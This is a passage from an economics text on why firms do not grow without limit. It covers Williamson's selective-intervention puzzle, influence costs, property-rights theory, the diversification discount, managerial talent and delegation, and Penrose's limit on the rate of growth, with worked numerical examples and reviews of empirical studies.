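Williamson's 1967 model fails for a similar reason, since it assumes that every order starts at the top. In the earlier example, a firm with eight levels made $13.4 million a day, and adding a ninth level reduced this to $10.8 million. Seven eight-level firms under one owner who left them alone would have the same 5.8 million production workers as the nine-level firm, but would make about $94 million a day in total. Merging would also avoid any limit on how fast a firm can train managers, because the acquired firms would bring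 their own.

Firms do stop merging, so something in the argument must be wrong. Williamson answered that a business cannot carry on exactly as before once it has a different owner.

### What changes when the owner changes

Williamson considered a manufacturer that buys a supplier from its owner-manager. She stays on as manager, sells parts to the rest of the firm at an agreed price, called a transfer price, and keeps whatever profit her division makes. The only new rule is that she must accept changes the parent company orders or lose her job. Under these terms, she still seems to have high-powered incentives, meaning that she takes most of the gain or loss from her own decisions.

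Suppose her division sells the parent 100,000 parts a year at $10 each, and they cost $9 each to make, so she keeps $100,000. If she skips $30,000 of maintenance, she keeps $130,000, even if the machines lose $80,000 in value. The parent now bears that loss, which she would have borne when she owned the machines. The parent can inspect them, but inspections cost money that nobody had to spend before the merger. Concern for her reputation may restrain her, but not if the gain is large enough.

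The parent can cheat as well. It could halve her income by cutting the transfer price to $9.50 or by charging her division another $50,000 for head-office services. An independent supplier could reject the new price and take its machines elsewhere, but she can't because the parent owns the machines. A guaranteed job doesn't protect her either, since the parent can keep employing her while using the accounts to erase her division's profit. Even an honest parent would struggle to prove that it hadn't manipulated the accounts, so she has reason to demand as much as possible for the business upfront and to expect little afterwards.

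Some New England manufacturers ran into both problems around 1900. They provided floor space, machines and materials to "inside contractors", who hired their own workers and received a negotiated price for each piece. The contractors took poor care of the machines and delayed improvements in production until they had agreed on new terms. Owners who thought a contractor was earning too much tried to recover the money at the next contract renewal.

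Williamson also recounts an incident that the economist Branko Horvat reported from a socialist enterprise. A computer centre was losing money, so the governing council promised the centre's staff a modest share of any improvement. A capable new manager then improved the results dramatically. The council had not expected the centre to do so well and would not let its staff earn more than other people, so it cancelled the scheme, and the centre went back to making losses.

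Firms therefore tend to pay division managers a salary. A salaried manager gains little by neglecting machines, need not worry much about transfer prices, and accepts changes of plan more readily. But she also has less reason to cut costs or try something new. An independent supplier that makes an improvement can refuse a customer who asks for a share of the gain. Inside a firm, a division that suggested the idea will also ask for a share, and head office will find it hard to refuse. The firm also tends to spread the cost of failures.

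Tenneco, an American conglomerate with almost 100,000 employees, bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980. Houston had 1,200 employees and a reputation for aggressive exploration. Tenneco promised to run it as an independent subsidiary and offered its staff special pay and bonuses. The package was slow to arrive, and a Tenneco vice-president explained that the company had to apply the same standard of compensation to everyone. By October 1981, Houston had lost 34% of its managers and 25% of its exploration staff, mainly to independent producers who offered them royalties on the oil they found. Some might have left without the merger, since the independents wanted them anyway. But having to apply the same pay standard to its other employees made it difficult for Tenneco to run Houston independently.

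### Politics inside the firm

Most large companies already employ salaried managers who own little of the business. When one such company buys another, no owner becomes an employee, so much of the loss just described never occurs. Williamson conceded that this brings the puzzle back almost unchanged. But a merger can still change how managers earn raises and promotions. A manager at an independent supplier gets ahead by bargaining hard with customers, but after a merger may do better by being agreeable to colleagues. Williamson considered this argument more speculative than the one about former owners, and the effect probably weaker, so he then looked for further costs in bureaucracy itself.

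One reason a merged firm cannot do everything its parts did is that managers interfere too much. Some overestimate how well they can handle complicated problems, while others want to use the firm's resources for their own ends. Managers also tolerate more failure from their own departments than from outside suppliers. A company can drop an outside supplier of ordinary bolts at the first late delivery, but it will investigate before closing its own bolt department, because employees expect fair treatment. The department's managers will lobby to replace worn-out machines one at a time, so nobody asks whether the firm should make its own bolts.

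*Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle* (Crémer, 2010) summarises Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's theory of influence costs, which develops the political side of this. People in an organisation spend time and ingenuity trying to sway decisions in their favour. Decisions get worse, either because the lobbying works or because the firm distorts its procedures to guard against it. Suppose two division managers want the same $10 million budget, and each spends $200,000 of staff time on the case for it. If their efforts cancel out, the money goes where it would have gone anyway, and the firm has lost $400,000 of staff time. If the managers ran separate firms, they might still have to persuade a bank, but neither could take the other's budget by winning over a shared boss.

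The boss can't stop lobbying by promising to ignore it. Lobbyists sometimes bring useful information, and once the boss has it, acting on it is best for the firm. Everyone knows this beforehand, so nobody would believe the promise.

### Ownership and the incentive to invest

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published a more formal answer in 1986, which Hart and John Moore later extended to more people and assets. In their property-rights theory, the owner of an asset decides how to use it in situations the contract does not cover. Ownership therefore affects how well each side would do if they stopped working together, which affects how they share the gains from cooperating.

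Suppose Ana runs a workshop that makes frames for Ben's furniture company. She could put $30,000 worth of effort into learning a better way to cut frames, which would add $50,000 to their joint profit. If they parted and she still had the workshop, she could use the technique to earn an extra $40,000 from other customers, but without the workshop the technique would earn her nothing. They can't write a contract that pays her for learning, because no court could tell how hard she had tried. Instead they bargain afterwards, and each gets what they could have earned alone plus half of whatever they gain by working together.

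If Ana owns the workshop, she gets $40,000 plus half of the remaining $10,000, or $45,000 in total. That is more than her effort costs, so she learns the technique. If Ben owns it, she couldn't earn anything from the technique on her own, so she gets half of the $50,000, or $25,000. That is $5,000 less than her effort costs, so she doesn't learn it.

Ben could also invest $10,000 in learning to design furniture around these frames, which would add $16,000 to their joint profit. If they parted, the skill would be worth $12,000 to him with the workshop and nothing without it.

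| Owner of the workshop | Ana's return on $30,000 | Ben's return on $10,000 | Who invests | Joint gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $45,000 | $8,000 | Ana | $20,000 |
| Ben | $25,000 | $14,000 | Ben | $6,000 |

If Ben buys the workshop, he invests more and Ana invests less, which leaves them $14,000 worse off overall. If his investment were the more valuable one, the merger would be a good idea. In this theory, the benefit and the cost of integration have the same cause. Ben cannot avoid the cost by promising to treat Ana as an independent supplier, because once she has learned the technique, he gains by bargaining as the owner.

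Ownership is the only source of incentives in this model, as Crémer points out, while real firms also use salaries, bonuses and promotions. Michael Riordan objected in 1990 that a firm can own a machine and lease it to a supplier without running the supplier's business. He thought integration meant control over a unit's management and accounts. An owner with that control learns more about the unit but can no longer credibly promise its manager a large bonus, because the owner could alter the figures used to calculate the bonus.

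Grossman and Hart assumed that a merger gives a firm no new information, since it could audit an independent supplier as thoroughly as a subsidiary. Williamson disagreed, arguing that employees of the same firm share an interest in its survival, so the innocent ones will often tell an auditor where to look. An independent supplier's staff are more likely to protect one another, because any cost the auditor rejects comes out of their own firm's profit. If he was right, better information is a benefit of merging to weigh against the weaker incentives.

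### Impossible or only costly

Williamson called selective intervention impossible, but Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, argues that Williamson mostly identified costs of integration itself. For example, a former owner who runs down the machines would do so even if head office never intervened. Only the parent's temptation to break its promises about prices, rewards and promotions bears directly on intervention. Foss would weigh these costs against the risk of hold-up between separate firms, and notes that the comparison depends on how well courts enforce contracts. Where they enforce them badly, a firm may keep its promises better than a trading partner would.

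Crémer thinks that in every model that solves the puzzle of why firms do not grow without bound, the owner "stays in the game" after the merger and cannot commit to behaving as if it had never happened. In older theories of contracts, the owner writes a contract and then has no further role. The argument for merging therefore fails at its first step, which is that the merged firm can do everything its parts did.

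A merger can weaken incentives even when the owner means well. In Crémer's 1995 model, a manager works hard partly because a bad result would make the owner doubt the manager's ability. After a merger, the owner can observe that ability directly and will keep a capable manager who has had a bad year. Keeping the manager is reasonable and hurts nobody at the time, but it removes one of the manager's reasons to work hard.

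A merged firm may interfere with its divisions because it can't leave them alone or because its head chooses to intervene. Hanson finds the second explanation more plausible. A chief executive who rarely intervened would have little to do and should arguably earn less than the division managers, so chief executives have a reason to intervene more than is good for the firm. But investors could profit by finding one who was content to do little. A firm with such a head could keep buying others, and it is surprising that no firm has bought far more than the rest. The commitment problems Crémer describes would remain whoever was in charge.

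The evidence from inside firms is mixed. In a later essay, *More on Selective Intervention*, Foss recalls his case study of Oticon, a Danish hearing-aid maker that tried a very flat, decentralised organisation. He found that the problem of selective intervention made the experiment hard to sustain. But in a newer study, Foss, Phillip Nell, Torben Pedersen and Michael Glock twice surveyed 528 subunits of a large European financial company, across 13 countries and 48 functions such as IT and human resources. Subunits were better at carrying out the company's strategy when staff in their function thought that headquarters intervened often.

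Foss suggests that frequent intervention becomes predictable and shows people what headquarters wants, while occasional intervention leaves them unsure. If so, intervening rarely could be worse than intervening all the time. But the study covered one company and measured how well subunits followed a strategy, not whether the strategy made money. It also cannot show how the subunits would have done as independent firms.

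The size of firms depends less on whether selective intervention is impossible or merely expensive than on whether the expense grows with the firm. Most of the costs that Williamson describes arise each time a firm takes over another business, and may be no larger for the hundredth acquisition than for the first. If so, one firm could still own every maker of specialised parts, and these costs leave the same gap in the explanation as asset specificity did. Influence costs could grow faster than the firm, because each new division competes with more rivals for head office's attention, but this is a conjecture about lobbying that doesn't follow from the theory.

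### Canbäck's test

Canbäck looked for these costs in data on the 784 largest American manufacturers in 1998, all with sales above $500 million. He took four costs of size from Williamson's earlier work and chose a measurable stand-in for each. He compared these measures with the firms' growth over the previous five years and with their profitability, defined as the return on shareholders' money minus the return investors require.

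| Supposed cost of size | Stand-in | Firms with data | Result when tested separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers feel detached from specialised jobs | Labour cost per employee | 146 | Slower growth, no clear effect on profitability |
| Managers become insulated from criticism | Top managers' years with the firm; age of the firm | 163; 638 | Slower growth, mixed effect on profitability |
| Incentives are weak | Research spending as a share of sales | 489 | No effect on growth, slightly lower profitability |
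| Messages get distorted | Number of levels | 386 | Slightly slower growth, no clear effect on profitability |

The two indirect measures of managers' insulation together accounted for 23% of the differences in growth but only 3% of the differences in profitability. When Canbäck tested all four costs together, distorted messages had no clear effect. Economies of scale offset much of the harm, so size had little overall relation to performance. He estimated that without the costs of size, the 100 largest firms would have grown about four percentage points faster each year and been worth $5.4 trillion instead of $4.8 trillion, though he called the calculation crude.

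The stand-ins are too indirect to support that figure. High wages, long-serving managers and old companies are common in mature industries, where growth is slow for other reasons, and Canbäck did not control for industry. Causation may also run the other way, since a firm that grew quickly between 1993 and 1998 probably hired many of its managers recently, which would shorten their average service. Only 57 firms had data on both labour costs and managers' service. The study shows fairly clearly that old manufacturers grew more slowly than young ones, but not that bureaucracy was the reason.

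He also found that large firms with separate divisions performed better than those run as a single unit, which bears more directly on selective intervention. This suggests a head office can leave its units alone to some extent and benefit from it, although better-run firms may also be more likely to adopt divisions.

### The diversification discount

Conglomerates, firms with divisions in unrelated industries, offer a more direct test. Their divisions have little to coordinate, so head office should find it easy to leave them alone. If a conglomerate is worth less than its divisions would be as separate companies, combining them must have done some harm.

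The usual method compares each division with specialised firms in its industry. If V is the market value of the whole firm (shares plus debt), Sᵢ the sales of division i, and mᵢ the value per dollar of sales of the median specialised firm in that industry, then

excess value = ln(V / ΣSᵢmᵢ)

Suppose a firm sells $200 million of furniture and $200 million of toys. Specialised furniture makers are worth $1 per dollar of sales and specialised toymakers $1.50, so the firm's two divisions should be worth $500 million in total. If investors value the firm at $450 million, it has a diversification discount of 10%.

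Lang and Stulz in 1994 and Berger and Ofek in 1995 found that diversified American firms traded, on average, at a discount to benchmarks based on comparable single-business firms. Many economists took this as evidence that diversification destroys value, but the businesses that end up in conglomerates may have been weak to begin with. Suppose a firm worth $100 million, the same as its benchmark, buys one worth $80 million whose benchmark is also $100 million. The merged firm is worth $180 million, a 10% discount to its combined benchmark of $200 million, even though the merger destroyed no value.

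CFA Institute's *Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?* (2002), a digest of research by Graham, Lemmon and Wolf, reports that acquired units typically traded at a significant discount before the merger. Villalonga (2004) cites similar findings for firms that later diversified. When she used business units drawn from census data instead of the divisions that companies report in their accounts, the discount on diversified firms became a premium.

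Survival can distort the comparison too. A conglomerate's stronger divisions can support a weak one through a recession that would bankrupt it as a separate firm. Weak specialists therefore drop out of the data while weak conglomerates remain, which makes the surviving specialists look better. *Survival and value* (Altieri, 2023) develops this explanation. In its American data, the discount was 15.8% among the firms most likely to survive and statistically indistinguishable from zero among those closest to distress.

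The discount has not vanished everywhere. *Capital Market Conditions and the Value of Corporate Diversification for Japanese Firms* (Ushijima and Sasaki, 2025) found an average discount of 8.3% among listed Japanese companies from 2000 to 2019, after adjusting for size, profitability and several other differences. Before those adjustments, the yearly figure ranged from a 21.4% discount to a 4.8% premium. Conglomerates did relatively well during the banking crisis of the early 2000s and badly in the late 2010s, when credit was cheap. Moving money between divisions is worth more when banks are reluctant to lend. Bureaucracy presumably changes slowly, so a discount that varies this much with the credit market is a poor measure of it.

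Boguth, Duchin and Simutin (2022), in *Dissecting Conglomerate Valuations*, found a way to value a conglomerate's divisions without using specialised firms. Their estimates differ considerably from the values of specialised firms in the same industries, partly because divisions can draw on money from the rest of the company. This casts doubt on the usual practice of using specialised firms as the benchmark for divisions.

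Hund, Monk and Tice, in *The Berger-Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching*, go further and attribute the American discount to the choice of comparison firms. In their data for 1977 to 2016, the usual method matched diversified firms with specialists that were on average 15 times smaller. Investors pay less per dollar of sales for larger firms, whether diversified or not. A firm with $400 million of sales was worth about $1.60 per dollar of sales, and one with $200 million about $1.78. Comparing the larger firm with two of the smaller ones therefore produces a discount of 10.7% even if diversification has no effect. Specialised firms as large as the conglomerates showed almost the same discount. When Hund and colleagues matched firms by sales and age instead, diversified firms had a premium, and when they combined the two methods, the difference was about zero.

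This is strong evidence against a special penalty for owning unrelated businesses, but much weaker evidence that size itself does no harm, because comparing firms of equal size removes any effect of size from the result. Hund and colleagues think investors pay more for small, young firms because their future growth is more uncertain and could be very high. But a firm whose costs rose as it grew would also be worth less per dollar of sales, and we cannot distinguish between these explanations from the discount alone.

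## Managerial talent, delegation and trust

Even if owning several businesses does little harm in itself, a firm may run short of people who can manage them. Good managers are rare, and each has limited attention. Around 1930, Austin Robinson and other economists argued that this limits the size of firms, but their argument did not explain why some firms are so much larger than others.

### Why the best manager does not run everything

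Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, started from the assumption that people differ in managerial talent. Every firm in his model has one manager, and

output = x · g(f(n, k))

where x is the manager's talent, n the number of workers and k the amount of capital. The function f describes what the workers and capital could produce together. The function g is concave, so each addition to what the manager oversees raises output by less than the one before.

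A simple version leaves out capital and sets output equal to x · n^θ, where x is the manager's talent, n is the number of workers, and θ is between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.5 and workers earn $100 a day. Maria can bring in $4,000 × √n a day after paying for materials. Tom is half as talented, so he can bring in $2,000 × √n. Each hires workers until another would add less than $100 a day.

| Manager | Workers | Daily revenue | Daily wages | Daily profit |
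|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 400 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Tom | 100 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Maria has twice Tom's talent but four times his workers and profit. Tom stays in business because Maria's attention is already stretched across her own 400 workers, and she would lose money by taking over his 100. Her revenue would rise by about $9,400, to about $89,400, while her wage bill would rise by $10,000.

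In the model, talent also determines who becomes a manager. Someone who could bring in only $200 × √n with n workers would earn the most by hiring one worker, and would then make $100, the same as that worker. Anyone less talented would earn more as an employee.

How many more workers a more talented manager employs depends heavily on θ. A manager with 10% more talent than another employs 21% more workers if θ is 0.5, about 2.6 times as many if it is 0.9, and nearly 14,000 times as many if it is 0.99. If θ were 1, the most talented manager would employ everyone. Lucas assumed that returns diminish as a firm grows, much as Coase assumed that organising becomes harder. He tested the model's implications for average firm size on American data, but a trend in average size cannot show why a manager's talent counts for less in a larger firm.

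### The cost of learning and the cost of asking

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, offered a reason why a manager's attention runs out. In his model, production consists of solving problems. Workers learn to solve the most common ones and pass the rest to a specialist, who passes the hardest to someone even more specialised. This reduces the total amount of learning, because only a few people need to know the rare solutions, but it uses up the specialists' time.

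Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and passes on a fraction q of them, and each question takes up a fraction h of a specialist's day. One specialist can then serve

n = 1/(hq)

workers. If workers pass on a quarter of their problems and a question takes a tenth of a day, n is 40.

The firm can also choose how much its workers learn. Suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and every $2 a day spent on a person's knowledge halves the share of problems that person cannot solve. The table shows what happens if the firm picks the amounts of learning that maximize output per person, after subtracting the cost of learning. The last column shows how much the firm would gain by adding a second level of specialists above the first.

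| Case | Problems workers solve themselves | Workers per specialist | Gain from another level, per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 74% | 39 | $0.16 |
| Questions take half as long | 51% | 40 | $0.20 |
| Learning costs half as much | 86% | 74 | $0.04 |

Easier communication hardly changes the span of control here, because workers learn less and ask almost twice as many questions. It affects firm size mainly by making it more worthwhile to add another level of specialists, which would expand a firm from about 40 people to about 1,500. Easier learning nearly doubles the span, because workers ask less often. But it also leaves less for higher specialists to do, so a firm with two levels grows while one with more levels may drop a level and shrink. The exact numbers depend on how common the hard problems are.

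In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard studied the earnings and organisation of American lawyers, who sell solutions to problems, and found patterns that mostly fit the theory. They estimated that working in hierarchies raises the legal industry's output by at least 30%.

In Garicano's model, managers' limited time limits the size of the group that one top specialist can serve. The economist Geerolf describes this as a maximum size for firms, but an owner could hire a second top specialist and build a second group at the same cost per problem, just as the chairmaker could build a second factory. Beyond a certain size, then, a larger firm has neither an advantage nor a disadvantage in the model. But the owner can build the second group only if they can find someone to leave in charge of it.

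### A management experiment in Indian textile firms

Nicholas Bloom and several other economists ran into this difficulty while testing whether better management makes firms more productive. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), they gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms and compared those plants with a control group. The trial covered 17 firms and ran from 2008 to 2011, according to *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action.

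The consultants recommended 38 practices that are standard in American factories, such as formal quality control, better stock records and performance-based pay. The treated plants increased their use of these practices from about 25% to 63%, according to calculations from the trial's data in *Lack of Selection and Limits to Delegation* (Akcigit, Alp and Peters, 2020). Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years the firms that received the advice had opened more plants. They seem not to have adopted the practices earlier mainly because they did not know about them or doubted their value.

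According to Bloom (2011), the badly managed firms survived competition because tariffs restricted imports, new firms lacked finance, and well-managed firms could not expand. Members of the owning family held every senior management position in the sample, so a firm could grow only as large as the family's male members could manage. The owner of one of the best-managed firms said he could not expand because he had "no sons, no brothers".

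The evidence that advice raised productivity is strong for such a small sample, because the researchers assigned it at random. The link between firm size and the number of male relatives is only a correlation, and family wealth might explain it, since rich families might have both more relatives in the business and more money to invest in it. The owners' explanations make a shortage of trusted managers more plausible, but they come from only 17 firms in one industry.

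Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) reports that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used many more than the control plants, and that a significant gap in performance remained. The survival of good practices depended on a few people's attention, since two of the most common reasons for dropping one were that a manager had left and that the directors had no time for it.

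Many of the practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firm, but few to other firms. A family can apparently copy a method from one plant to another more easily than it can find someone else to run a plant.

Better management did not increase every measure of size. By the time of the follow-up, the treated plants had cut their workforce by a quarter and had 26.7% more looms per employee, according to the research organisation Innovation Growth Lab.

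### How much weak delegation explains

Akcigit and colleagues asked how much larger Indian firms would be if their owners could delegate as easily as American owners can. The average manufacturing plant has 2.7 employees in India and 42.7 in the United States. Hired employees make up only 14% of people in managerial occupations in India, compared with 91% in the United States. The rest are owners or unpaid relatives.

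In their model, an owner has a fixed amount of managing time, T, and divides it equally among n products. Without outside managers, profit is proportional to

T^σ · n^(1 – σ)

They estimated σ at 0.47 from the textile experiment, so profit is proportional to the number of products raised to the power 0.53. Ten products bring in only about 3.4 times as much profit as one. Lucas's model has the same diminishing returns, and the exponent is very nearly the same as in the example of Maria and Tom.

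Once the firm reaches a certain size, the owner hires managers. How much they add depends on their skill and on α, the efficiency of delegation. α is low if employees shirk or steal, or if the owner has to spend time checking on them. But as long as α is above zero, hiring managers removes the diminishing returns, so beyond some size every additional product adds the same amount to profit. A lower α only makes each product less profitable and raises the size at which hiring managers becomes profitable.

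Firms might also hire few managers because they are too small to need them. The researchers therefore allowed other barriers to growth to differ between India and America. To separate managers' skills from the conditions they work in, they used the jobs Indian immigrants held before and after moving to America. They concluded that the same manager is about half as effective in an Indian firm as in an American one.

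Giving Indian firms the American α would raise their average size by only 3.6%. On the raw figures, that would take the average plant from 2.7 employees to 2.8. Giving American firms the Indian α would reduce their average size by about 14%. The effect in India is small because, in the model, about 89% of new Indian firms are subsistence businesses that never grow and have no use for a manager, compared with 40% of new American firms.

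Under other assumptions, the increase in the size of Indian firms ranged from 0.6% to 6.5%, so the basic conclusion is fairly robust. But the model takes the share of subsistence businesses among new firms as given, and if ambitious people don't start firms because they expect to have nobody to run them, the true effect would be larger. Weak delegation matters more for income than for firm size, and accounts for 11% of the gap in income per person between the two countries.

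### Whether an owner can simply hire talent

Lucas's limit applies to one manager, but a firm can employ many. Maria could buy Tom's business and pay him to keep running it. The combined firm would have 500 workers and bring in $100,000 a day, the same total as the two businesses brought in before. A shortage of good managers limits what an economy can produce, but it does not by itself prevent one firm from employing all of them. Walmart, Lego and Ford, which Akcigit and colleagues mention as family-owned companies, became very large by hiring professional managers.

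Delegating to Tom helps Maria only if she can rely on him. If she has to watch him constantly because he no longer owns the business, he saves her little time. So if trust matters, we would expect owners to delegate more where people trust one another.

Akcigit and colleagues tested this across 22 Indian states, measuring trust by the share of residents who agreed that most people can be trusted. Firms in high-trust states were more likely to hire outside managers, while owners with large families were less likely to. Family size was more strongly related to firm size where trust was low. A household 10% larger was associated with a firm about 5% larger in a state where 20% of people trusted others, and about 1.5% larger in a state where 50% did.

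The theory predicts that contrast, but the estimate is imprecise. Most Indian manufacturers are also so small that relatives may be their main source of labour as well as management. A family with more adults would then have a larger firm even if its owner trusted everybody.

In *The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) studied larger firms, almost 4,000 of them in the United States, Europe and Asia. They measured how much freedom headquarters gave plant managers over investment, hiring, production and sales. Firms with headquarters in high-trust regions delegated significantly more. In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues attributed about half of the variation in delegation to trust.

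High-trust regions differ from others in many ways, including wealth and the quality of their courts, so the researchers also compared subsidiaries of multinational companies. Plant managers had more freedom when people in the company's home country tended to trust people in the plant's country. The result held when they used religious similarity between the two countries to isolate differences in trust. This is better evidence that trust itself matters, although a shared religion might also make it easier to communicate or judge whom to hire.

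The trust evidence answers the objection for a mill owner who has no more brothers to appoint as managers. He may be able to hire capable managers, but they won't free much of his time if he can't trust them. Lack of trust is a much weaker explanation of why Walmart is not ten times larger, because Walmart already relies on professional managers. In Akcigit and colleagues' model, a firm that does so earns as much from its hundredth product as from its fiftieth.

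## Penrose's limit on the rate of growth

Even a firm that trusts its professional managers cannot add new ones as quickly as it likes. In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that managers become fully useful only after they have worked together in a particular firm, and that this process cannot be sped up much. In her account, this limits how fast a firm can grow but not how large it can eventually become.

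### Why a firm cannot simply hire more managers

According to Mahoney's *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*, Penrose based her theory on interviews with managers, long visits to companies and business histories. She saw management as a team whose members have learned how their colleagues work and how their firm does things. A furniture company's sales manager might know which customers change their orders late and which foreman can cope with the changes. Even a talented outsider lacks this knowledge, so the firm can't hire someone who already has it.

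Newcomers have to learn from people who already know the firm. Tan and Mahoney (2007), in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*, explain that decisions inside a firm are too complex to write down in a manual, so experienced managers teach mostly face to face and by giving newcomers real work. These managers also have to plan the expansion and run the existing business, so the time they can spare for teaching limits how many newcomers the firm can absorb in a year. If it hires more than that, both the old business and the new one suffer.

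Growth also creates a reason to grow again. When an expansion is finished, the people who planned it have time for other work. The newcomers now know the firm, and problems that once needed a meeting have become routine. Much of what these managers know is useful only in their own firm, so they are worth more there than to another employer, and the firm gains by finding new work for them. Penrose therefore described the managerial limit as "receding". Kor and Mahoney (2004) read her as applying the same argument to top technical staff.

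Kaldor argued in 1934 that management limits a firm's size only while conditions are changing. Penrose's limit also depends on change, but the change is the firm's own expansion. A firm that stopped growing would soon have more managers than it needed, even in an unsettled market.

### A simple model

Suppose a firm's management grows in step with the rest of its business. To grow by a fraction g in a year, it needs g recruits for each existing manager. Each recruit takes up a fraction c of an experienced manager's year, and running the present business takes up a share r of all the experienced managers' time. The time left over is 1 – r, so the fastest the firm can grow is

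g = (1 – r)/c

If r is 0.8 and c is 0.5, the ceiling is 40% a year. A firm with 100 managers has 20 to spare, and they can train 40 recruits.

A firm that tries to grow faster than the ceiling may end up smaller than one that keeps to it. In the table, one firm keeps to the ceiling, while the other hires 60 recruits in the first year and expands its business to match. The faster-hiring firm can fully train only 40 of them that year, so it has to train the other 20 in the second year.

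| | Firm that keeps to the ceiling | Firm that hires too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Managers at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Recruits in year 1 | 40 | 60 |
| Experienced managers in year 2 | 140 | 140 |
| Needed to run the business in year 2 | 112 | 128 |
| Needed to finish training earlier recruits | 0 | 10 |
| Left to train new recruits | 28 | 2 |
| Recruits in year 2 | 56 | 4 |
| Managers after two years | 196 | 164 |

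The hasty firm grows by 60% and then by 2.5%. This slowdown after fast growth is the Penrose effect.

The ceiling doubles to 80% if training takes a quarter of a year instead of half a year, and halves to 20% if the existing business takes up 90% of managers' time. If newcomers needed no training, as might be true of copies of an AI agent, c would be zero and there would be no ceiling.

The firm's size does not appear in the formula, so a firm with 10,000 managers can grow by 40% a year just as a firm with 100 can. Starting from ten people, a firm growing at that rate would have more employees than Walmart within 37 years, and would need to employ everyone on Earth after about 61. Many firms are older than that and still small, so Penrose's limit cannot be the main reason for their size. It could at most explain why a young firm is not yet large.

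That changes if r or c rises as the firm grows. If control loss or office politics gradually took up all of the managers' time, r would reach 1 and growth would stop. The firm would then have a maximum size, set by diseconomies of scale rather than by the time needed to train managers.

### Adjustment costs

Economists in the 1960s and 1970s modeled Penrose's ceiling as a cost that rises with the speed of growth. Robert Lucas, who later wrote the theory of managerial talent, was one of them. These adjustment costs can include managers' time and anything else that makes rapid change expensive, such as installing machines in a hurry.

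Suppose each percentage point of growth is worth $1 million to a firm, and growing by g percent in a year costs $50,000 × g². Growing by 10% brings in $10 million and costs $5 million, while growing by 20% brings in $20 million and costs just as much. The firm does best at 10%, because each further point would cost more than it is worth. Growing by 10% in each of two years costs roughly half as much as growing by 20% in one. If a firm twice as large has twice the gains and twice the costs, its best growth rate is still 10%, so this version also sets no limit on the firm's final size.

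A firm that understood these costs would spread its expansion evenly over several years, so one year of fast growth would usually follow another. Most researchers who test Penrose's theory look for the opposite, a slowdown after fast growth. They should expect one only if firms sometimes overshoot, or expand in bursts and pause to recover. Finding no slowdown would therefore not refute the idea of a ceiling.

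The economist Paul Geroski doubted that adjustment costs were very high, because they seem to have little visible effect on firms' growth rates. *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory* (Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson, 2007) cites this view and suggests another reason growth slows. Penrose wrote when manufacturers had immense opportunities, and she assumed that a firm could always find something worth doing. If opportunities are limited, a firm will take the easiest ones first and find each later expansion harder, even with plenty of trained managers.

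### Do firms slow down after growing fast?

The usual test compares a firm's growth in one year with its growth the year before, leaving out employees gained through acquisitions. A coefficient of –0.1 means a firm that grew ten percentage points faster last year tends to grow one point slower this year.

Lockett, Wiklund and colleagues (2011), in *Organic and Acquisitive Growth*, studied 11,525 Swedish firms between 1987 and 1996 and found a coefficient of –0.096. In the most recent test, *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory*, Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on 144,705 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2019 and found a coefficient of –0.440, more than four times as large. It was –0.498 for firms below the median size and –0.299 for the rest, and it stayed negative in every group and robustness check they tried.

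The slowdown therefore looks well established, but its cause does not. Firms also slow down through regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusual result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a furniture maker with 100 employees takes on 20 more for a large hotel order and lets them go afterwards. Its workforce grows by 20% and then shrinks by 17%, although its managers coped well. A clerical error has a similar effect, because an employee count that is too high makes growth look too fast that year and too slow the next. If a firm's workforce only fluctuated at random around a fixed level, a simple comparison of growth in successive years would give a coefficient of –0.5.

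The Swedish and Dutch studies also compare each firm with its own average, to allow for lasting differences between firms. This can make growth appear to slow after a fast year even when it doesn't. If a firm grows faster than its average in one year, its growth in the other years must on the whole be below that average. If growth were purely random, a simple regression of this kind would give a coefficient of about –0.25 with four years of data per firm, roughly what the Dutch study has, and about –0.11 with nine, roughly what the Swedish study has. Both studies also adjust for size, age and other things, so one cannot simply subtract these figures from their results, but the figures are large enough to make the studies' coefficients hard to interpret.

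Chance also matters more in small firms. The median size in the Dutch study was 11 employees, so a single departure could reduce a typical firm's workforce by 9%. Many of these firms probably had only one or two managers, whereas Penrose was writing about management teams. Firms that were 10% larger than their own usual size tended to grow about four percentage points more slowly the following year. That might be due to chance or to firms having a preferred size, but neither would be a limit on the rate of growth.

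In their 2007 paper, Lockett and colleagues avoided the problem with averages by analysing changes in growth from one year to the next in 6,433 Swedish firms that had grown over the whole decade. The coefficient was –0.63, but the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from –1.5 to 0.2. Among firms that were growing in the current year, it was –0.70 and statistically significant. Among the others, it was close to zero.

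They preferred the result for growing firms because Penrose's theory is about such firms. But sorting firms by the outcome that the analysis is supposed to explain can distort the result. Another concern is that estimates from the same country and decade range from –0.1 to –0.7, depending on the method and on which firms the researchers include.

### Are managers the reason?

Regression to the mean should affect firms whether or not they are short of experienced managers. If Penrose was right, the slowdown should be worse where managers are scarce or take longer to train, so the more useful tests compare firms that differ in these respects.

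Tan and Mahoney (2005), in *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, studied Japanese firms that had entered American industries. Rapid expansion led to slower growth afterwards in industries that were highly unionised or globalised, or that relied on knowledge that is hard to write down. The last result fits Penrose's argument especially well, since such knowledge presumably takes longer to teach.

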